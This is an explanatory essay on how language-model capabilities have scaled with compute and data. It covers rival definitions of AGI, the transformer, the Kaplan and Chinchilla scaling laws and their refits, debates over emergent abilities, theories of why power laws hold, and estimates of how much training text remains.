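# How AI capabilities have scaled toward and beyond human level, and the breakthroughs expected next

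## What is being scaled, and what "human level" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. Most of its progress since the late 2010s has come from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and from scaling, which means building roughly the same kind of system again with more computing power, more data and better training methods so that it performs better. By late 2026 such systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and senior people at the leading AI companies disagreed in public about whether the machines had reached human level. Much of that disagreement is about what "human level" means, though part of it is about the machines themselves.

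### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns one list of numbers into another. The adjustable numbers in the calculation are called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more, too many to set by hand, so developers start with random values and use a training program to adjust them in small steps.

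Text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text the network produces a probability for every token that might come next, and the training program checks these against the token that did come next. The penalty for a poor guess is the prediction loss:

loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right token. A certain and correct guess costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out for every parameter which direction of change would lower that average, moves each parameter a little that way, and goes on to the next batch. Nobody programs in grammar or arithmetic. But a network that can add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't, so the pressure to lower the loss is also a pressure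 to acquire such abilities.

Developers call this first stage pretraining. It uses a very large collection of text and produces a model that can continue almost any document but won't reliably answer a question. Post-training is all the training after that. It uses examples of good answers, human ratings, and automatic checks, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and the training program adjusts it toward the attempts that earn reward. When people use the model, its parameters ordinarily don't change, so it keeps what it picks up from a conversation only while its input includes the text of that conversation or notes on it.

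### The four inputs

A developer who wants a better model can raise the compute that goes into training, the amount of data, the quality of the methods, or the compute that the model uses while it works on a task. Compute here means a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For training, a simple approximation gives it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters means running the calculation backwards, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would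 take about 475 years, and 20,000 such chips would take about nine days. The formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for them only the parameters in that part count.

The formula includes data as the number of tokens, but quality matters too, and a developer can improve a model by removing bad text from its training data. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict performance from size, data or compute, and developers can use them to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

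Algorithmic progress has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure it by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the old performance with half the operations, it is twice as efficient. Inference compute, the compute a model uses on a task, is roughly 2 × parameters operations per token, because inference doesn't need the backward calculation used in training. A model that writes a hundred times as much reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much compute. Developers pay for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for inference at every use.

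### Rival definitions of AGI

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. No particular loss value corresponds to matching a person, so people who speak of human-level AI, or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), have had to choose their own threshold.

The term AGI was first used by a small community of researchers who, in the 1990s, still hoped to build thinking machines when most of their field had given up. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) traces how its meaning has shifted since. Generality means breadth, which is independent of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but users could ask them for almost anything, so Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with them. Many others now use the term for machines that surpass people. *Levels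 of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses separate scales for performance and generality, and adds a third for autonomy.

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do some kinds of work. The charter also has no rule for measuring "most", and counting jobs, hours or wages could give different answers. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording that doesn't mention economics, "generally smarter than humans".

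Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg starts his scale of AI capability at the level of an ordinary person, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as creating a new scientific theory or a symphony. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI. In Legg's proposed test, a system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings then search for months for something ordinary that it can't do. The system passes only if they find nothing, so a single failure is enough to fail it, however well it does on other tasks.

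Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human could pass, so the standard is close to Legg's full AGI and far above the minimal kind. In September 2026, Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched an institute with an essay that similarly defines AGI by all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, they added that current systems still failed at some basic tasks and that they expected those gaps to close soon.

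### A scoring scheme, and uneven abilities

"All the cognitive capabilities" is hard to check without a list. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and breaks this down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed that theory over about a century by giving people many different mental tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. Each cluster of scores counts as a broad ability. The paper uses ten abilities worth 10 points each, so a total of 100 means AGI, and scores two OpenAI models on this scale.

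| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

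Newer models have since replaced both. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two on their project page, so the totals date from 2025 and don't show how current models perform. The pattern of scores has proved more useful than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new information, a profile that researchers call jagged. Scores are high where training data is plentiful. Developers work around some of the gaps, for example by feeding a model a huge amount of text at once because it can't remember what it read the day before, or by attaching a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that these workarounds can make a system look more general than it is.

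Later models have been uneven too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the model, which are 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. Percentages on different tests share no scale, so the size of the gap is not meaningful, but it would be rash to infer the second score from the first.

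Adding up ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 with a zero for storing new information in long-term memory, and still be badly impaired. The essay *Continual Learning* relays a criticism by Fourati, who proposed in 2025 to replace the plain average with a measure based on the generalized mean, a family of averages that differ in how much weight they give low scores. One member of the family is the geometric mean, which here is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5 has a zero among its ten scores, so its geometric mean is zero, while its scores add up to 57. Choosing between the two figures is a judgment about whether a mind that can't form lasting memories is half of a general intelligence or none.

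*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also questions the tests themselves, because nobody has established that a test built for people measures the same property in a machine. Repeating twenty digits after hearing them once takes a remarkable memory in a person, but a language model still has the digits in its input when it repeats them. The century of evidence behind the theory comes from human brains, so it can't settle whether the tests measure the same property in machines.

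### One system, several verdicts

An AI system could prove theorems that no expert could prove and still learn a new job worse than a trainee does. The first part has already happened. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, as reported in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). To illustrate the second part, suppose a manager in an accounts office explains to a trainee and an AI system how the firm handles disputed invoices. By the end of the month, the trainee deals with cases that the manager never mentioned, while the system looks up its notes of the explanation. *Continual Learning* distinguishes the ability to store an experience from the ability to become better at the work because of it.

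In Agüera y Arcas's view, the system was an AGI long before it proved any theorems. It fails Legg's minimal standard because it can't learn a job, as most people can, and the theorems don't count toward that standard because most people can't prove them. It also fails Hassabis's definition. The theorems are some evidence of ability at the top of the human range, but proving a conjecture that someone else has stated is different from developing general relativity, where Einstein had to find the theory as well as work it out. The proof adds no points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because its mathematics section ends at calculus and GPT-5 already had all ten points.

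The answer is least certain under OpenAI's charter. The system might meet its definition without learning anything on the job if more than half of valuable work consists of tasks that someone can fully describe in advance, but it fails if most of the value lies in what employees learn over months. Finding out which is true requires studying the work itself as well as testing the model.

A claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived conveys little information without a definition or a test. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test, and Legg called such declarations premature.

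### Which humans?

The comparison also depends on whom the machine has to match. Legg's minimal AGI has to match a typical person. Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult", which is a much more demanding standard than it sounds because a score of 100 requires high proficiency in all ten abilities, and a college degree doesn't guarantee that. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", a phrase Kanchwala dates to January 2025.

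Matching the best expert in every field is harder still, and no human has done it. Even that falls short of matching all experts together, because a research community divides up problems, catches its members' mistakes and accumulates results over decades. Much of what people call human achievement belongs to such groups. A model could beat every individual at every short task and still do worse than a well-run laboratory over five years. Conversely, ten thousand copies of a model no better than one competent engineer, running at once, may outproduce a large firm if they coordinate well.

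Hendrycks and colleagues use different terms for these cases. They use "AGI" for human-level AI, not for AI with the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people. Their term for the economy-wide case is "replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also reject earnings as a sign of general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone can also bring in billions.

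The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. By this definition, a machine that outdoes every mathematician but can't learn a clerk's job is not superintelligent. Ben Goertzel, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Because AI abilities are so uneven, a system doesn't pass that level at a single moment. It may overtake the best experts in one skill years before it catches up with a trainee in another.

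## 2017 to 2022: the discovery that performance follows computing power

By 2022, developers could estimate a language model's prediction loss before training it, from the number of parameters and tokens they planned to use. This required a type of network that could be trained on many chips at once, and then hundreds of training runs to find how loss depended on those two numbers. Working out how loss translates into ability is harder, and researchers still disagree about parts of it.

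### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading systems for translation and language modelling were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text in order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates at every token. Each update depends on the one before it, so a 1,000-token passage takes 1,000 sequential steps, and adding more chips doesn't reduce that number. Information from the third token also has to persist through hundreds of updates before it can affect a prediction near the end.

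Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of the running summary. Their design, the transformer, relies on attention, which earlier systems had mostly used as an addition to recurrence. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, its query, key and value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

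attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QKᵀ* / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns scores into weights. In the sentence "The clerk returned the invoices because they were wrong", if the query for "they" matches the key for "invoices" well, information about the invoices goes straight into the network's representation of "they", however many words separate the two. The network learns its queries and keys in training, so nobody specifies which words should match.

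During training the whole text is available, so a transformer can compute its predictions for every position at once, with a mask that stops each position from using later tokens. The number of sequential steps therefore doesn't grow with the length of the passage. However, every token has to be compared with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. After training, the model still generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the last.

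Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation, which researchers score by overlap with human translations (the BLEU scale). The larger transformer scored 28.4 on English to German after three and a half days of training on eight chips. An earlier combination of several recurrent models had scored 26.3 with about eight times the training compute. In the long run, the parallelism mattered more than the saving, because a developer with a thousand chips could now use them all to train one model.

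### The bitter lesson

It was still unclear whether that was a sensible use of a thousand chips. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

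Sutton's explanation is that building knowledge into a system helps during a research project and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and by that time someone else has far more computation. He predicted that breakthroughs would keep coming from learning, which uses compute during training, and from search, which uses it while the system works on a problem.

It is an argument from selected cases and gives no rate of improvement, so it couldn't be used to predict how much ten times the compute would improve performance. It also doesn't specify which general method to scale. Recurrent networks were general learners too, but they used extra chips inefficiently.

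### The first scaling laws for language models

Ten months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on it. Researchers had seen power laws in machine learning before, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) cites work going back to 1993. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. (They left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which made the trends cleaner.) Loss fell as a power of each input, provided that the other inputs weren't the bottleneck:

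*L*(*N*) ∝ *N*^−0.076, *L*(*D*) ∝ *D*^−0.095, *L*(*C*) ∝ *C*^−0.050

where *N* is parameters, *D* is tokens and *C* is training compute divided in the best way. The exponents are small, so the returns are too:

| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

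The regularity of the results impressed people. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of bending. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, improved in parallel with loss on the web text. Design details hardly mattered within the transformer family, where Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. Choosing a transformer did matter, because a type of recurrent network matched it on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones.

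Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to work out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They found that the best model size grows with compute *C* as *C*^0.73 and the amount of data only as *C*^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on less than twice as many tokens. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the most efficient approach was to train a very large model and end training well before it stopped improving.

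"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended increasing training data slowly as compute grew, but its equations implied that the loss predicted from compute would then eventually fall below the loss that the data could support. The paper estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Another possible explanation was that the recommendation on data was wrong.

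### GPT-3 as a test

OpenAI followed the advice in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), training eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, was ten times the size of any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token, and training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The power law held over another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure.

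"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) mainly tested whether lower loss brought useful abilities. Earlier models had needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 instead received an instruction, and sometimes a few dozen worked examples, in its input, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it answered 64% correctly with no examples and 71% with several. The higher score beat the 68% achieved by a system that had been trained for such questions and could look up documents. Larger models tended to benefit more from the examples.

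One critique at the time cited LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which doubling model size had recently added only 1.5 points. GPT-3 beat the previous best score by 8 points without examples in the prompt and by 18 points with them. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, but most results hardly changed when the team rescored GPT-3 using only questions that weren't in that data.

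*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that the model's abilities had come merely from more parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue. Other developers built even larger models but still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

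That turned out to be a mistake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best division of a fixed compute budget. They estimated it in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, and read off which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as *C*^0.50.
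- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied model size within each. Loss traced a valley, since too small a model lacks capacity and too large a one gets too few tokens, and the bottom of the valley moved as *C*^0.49.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses, which gave *C*^0.46.

All three estimates are far from 0.73. They imply that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, so ten times the compute means roughly three times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it toward the end of a run, and loss then drops further. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their models, so losses measured in the middle of a run missed that drop and made short training look worse than it is. Many of their models were also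 very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

The fitted formula is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with *N* is the penalty for having a finite model, and the term with *D* is the penalty for having learned from finite text. Spending everything on *N* shrinks one penalty and leaves the other where it was.

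DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as many tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
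| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of exam questions. Its score was also higher than forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023, over a year later. It was also cheaper to run because it was smaller. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla used a better optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), which helped in separate small tests, and because there were only two runs at this scale.

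The formula itself needed repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, where the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, had about 20. The reported uncertainty was so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. One of the original lead authors confirmed the cause, which was that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents for publication had made things worse. The new fit is:

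*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

This restores the ratio of about 20, so the practical advice survived, and the formula now agrees with it.

Researchers are still refining the scaling formulas. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas, and on one large collection of training runs, its formula predicted the performance of larger models with about a third of Chinchilla's error. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the valley method.

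### What a hundred times the compute buys

Chinchilla's training compute was about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Suppose a developer has a hundred times as much, 5.9 × 10²⁵, and keeps to 20 tokens per parameter. Then *D* = 20*N*, the compute is 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*², and *N* comes to 700 billion, with 14 trillion tokens. Both have grown tenfold. The original formula gives:

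| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, *E* | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size, *A*/*N*^α | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for finite data, *B*/*D*^β | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.94** | **1.81** |

That is a fall of 6%, which looks like a terrible bargain. The 2024 refit predicts a similar fall, from 1.97 to 1.89.

But scaling can only reduce the part of the loss above *E*. That part is 0.25 of Chinchilla's 1.94, and the larger run eliminates half of it. Loss is also measured per token on a logarithmic scale, so small differences compound. A fall of 0.12 raises the probability of the correct token by about 13% on average, which makes the true text of a 100-token passage around 200,000 times as probable.

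The improvement is also uneven across tokens, which the average doesn't show. Most tokens are either easy (the end of a common phrase) or unguessable (a stranger's surname), and a better model gains little on them. A few depend on following an argument or doing a sum. If the probability a model gave the right token rose from 1% to nearly 100% on one token in forty, that alone would account for nearly the whole fall from 1.94 to 1.81, and it would be most of the change that users noticed.

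Given Gopher's size and data, the same formula predicts a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU and nearly 11 points higher on BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks. For the hundredfold step, the formula predicts a drop in loss about twice as large as the difference between these two models.

None of this establishes how far loss can fall. The refit estimates the unavoidable loss at 1.82, slightly above the loss of 1.81 that the original formula predicts for the larger run. In 2026, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* fitted the smaller Chinchilla runs and estimated the unavoidable loss at about 1.9. Nobody has measured this minimum directly, and formulas that agree closely over the measured range can give different values for it.

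### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

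GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when the score jumped. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations scored no better than chance, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation scored clearly above it. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step also only began to help at around 10²³ operations. The thresholds varied between model families. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations to do the same sums as GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues expected better data to reduce the computation required.

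Some of the jumps may come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per token it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and on six BIG-bench tasks they found that loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still flat. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities appear only because of the choice of metric, and that a measure giving partial credit would show gradual progress.

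Wei and colleagues had already answered part of this. They noted that jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to pick a category, so long answers can't be the whole explanation, and that they had not been able to predict from a smooth loss curve the scale at which the score would rise sharply. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a later overview of attempts to predict large models from small ones, partly supports both sides, concluding that careful metrics can remove only some of the irregularity.

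For anyone using a model, a metric that gives no partial credit is often the right one, since an invoice total with one wrong digit is wrong. An ability measured this way still arrives just as suddenly for the user, but Schaeffer and colleagues' argument offers a way to anticipate it by tracking a smoother measure of performance.

### Predicting tasks from loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. Models of different sizes, trained on different numbers of tokens, then fall on the same curve. On some tasks, they score at chance until loss drops below a threshold, even when the metric is continuous. Because loss falls smoothly with size, a threshold in loss appears as a threshold in size, the pattern Wei and colleagues had seen.

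The relationship between loss and capability depends on the pretraining data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture and tokenization, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. When the data changes, the correspondence can break, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that different training text can give different task performance for the same compute. That makes sense if loss is an average, because two models can have equal loss while one is better at code and the other at casual conversation.

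Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found that in only 39% of cases did task performance closely follow the expected straight-line trend after a suitable transformation. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. A developer can therefore forecast a planned model's loss with some confidence and its broad ability with less, but needs evidence about a particular test to forecast that the model will pass it.

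### Why power laws?

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory to explain the scaling laws. Such a theory matters because it might predict when the laws will stop holding, and several have been proposed since.

One family of explanations starts from geometry. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) treats the data as points on a smooth surface, which a model learns in ever finer detail. Halving the gaps between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2^*d* times as many in *d* dimensions. Error therefore falls as a power of the amount of data, and the more dimensions the data has, the smaller the exponent. The same argument applies to parameters if each one helps to describe a small patch of the surface. Language varies in a great many ways, which would explain why its exponents are small.

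Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that knowledge and skills come in separate chunks, or quanta, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. If the *k*th chunk is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+α), then a network that has learned the first *n* chunks has a loss from the remaining ones proportional to *n*^−α. If the number of chunks a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count *N*, the loss follows a power law in *N*. Each skill can therefore arrive abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly, which would reconcile the scaling laws with the sudden jumps in ability that Wei and colleagues reported.

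In the quanta model, a network must see a chunk some minimum number of times to learn it, so learning rarer chunks takes more text. This implies a data exponent of α/(1+α), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent. But Kaplan and colleagues measured a larger exponent for data than for parameters, as did the 2024 refit of Chinchilla. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many chunks gradually in parallel instead of finishing one before starting the next.

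Other researchers try to explain the power law with Zipf's law, a regular pattern in language where a few words are very common and most are rare. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from this pattern, but it has to assume that the uncertainty in long stretches of text also grows as a power law. Why it would grow that way is still unexplained.

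Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have gone furthest toward predicting scaling exponents numerically, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. From these two measurements, with no fitted parameters, they predict the exponent that describes how loss falls with more data. The prediction matched training runs on a collection of simple stories and on Wikipedia text. Their theory covers only the case where data is the bottleneck. If it holds at larger scale, the exponent depends mostly on the text, and a developer who wants loss to fall faster with more data should look for different data.

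### What people thought scaling would still need

Brown and colleagues expected larger versions of GPT-3 to hit limits if they were trained only to predict text. Pretraining gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance, and useful assistants might need to pursue goals as well as make predictions. A text model also has no experience of the physical world. They suggested learning from human judgments, adding reinforcement learning, and training on images. Developers went on to use all three, and researchers later found scaling laws for reinforcement learning too.

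They also suggested a design change that proved unnecessary. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suspected this was because its design lets each token draw only on earlier ones, and proposed a large model whose tokens could draw on later ones too. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test with the one-directional design, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. This fits Sutton's lesson, and shows how hard it was to tell whether a failure required a new idea or only more compute.

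Another complaint was that GPT-3 needed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and scaling did not fix this. In their work on Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that models needed even more text. They estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, which raised the question of whether people had written that much good text.

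## 2022 to 2024: larger models and the worry about running out of text

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and disclosed far less about it than about GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then tuned using human feedback. It omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, along with further details of the data and training method, citing competition and safety.

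Outsiders had to guess GPT-4's size and training compute. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated from OpenAI's published loss trend that the model had about 17 trillion parameters if it used all of them on every token, or about 1.1 trillion if it used only some. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, which it attributes to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that training ran on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips averaged a third of their peak speed, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 70 times as many as GPT-3 needed.

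### Learning from instructions and ratings

A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this with instruction tuning. They collect requests paired with good answers and continue next-token training on them, so the model learns that an answer should follow a request.

Good answers are expensive to write, and it is easier to say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* such that

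probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning. The language model then writes many answers, and training adjusts the language model toward those that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI spent six months repeating this tuning for GPT-4 and added a separate reward for safe behaviour, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

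### Running only part of the network

The guess of 1.1 trillion parameters assumed a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, most of the parameters sit in blocks that process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a small router. The router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. The router is trained along with the rest of the network, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

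This separates how much a model can store from how much computation it needs to run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. A commenter on the forum post *how to update if pre training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If every parameter had worked on every token, the same run would have taken about 18 times as many operations. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold all the experts.

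### How much text is there?

When each token takes less computation, it is easier to use more tokens, and by 2022 the Chinchilla law already implied that developers should increase data as fast as model size. An early version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that high-quality English text would run out in 2024. The 2024 revision projected a later date, partly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as books and other curated text.

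The revision starts from Google's index, which holds roughly 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, and after allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, that gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can use that portion several times. Adjusting for both quality and reuse, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

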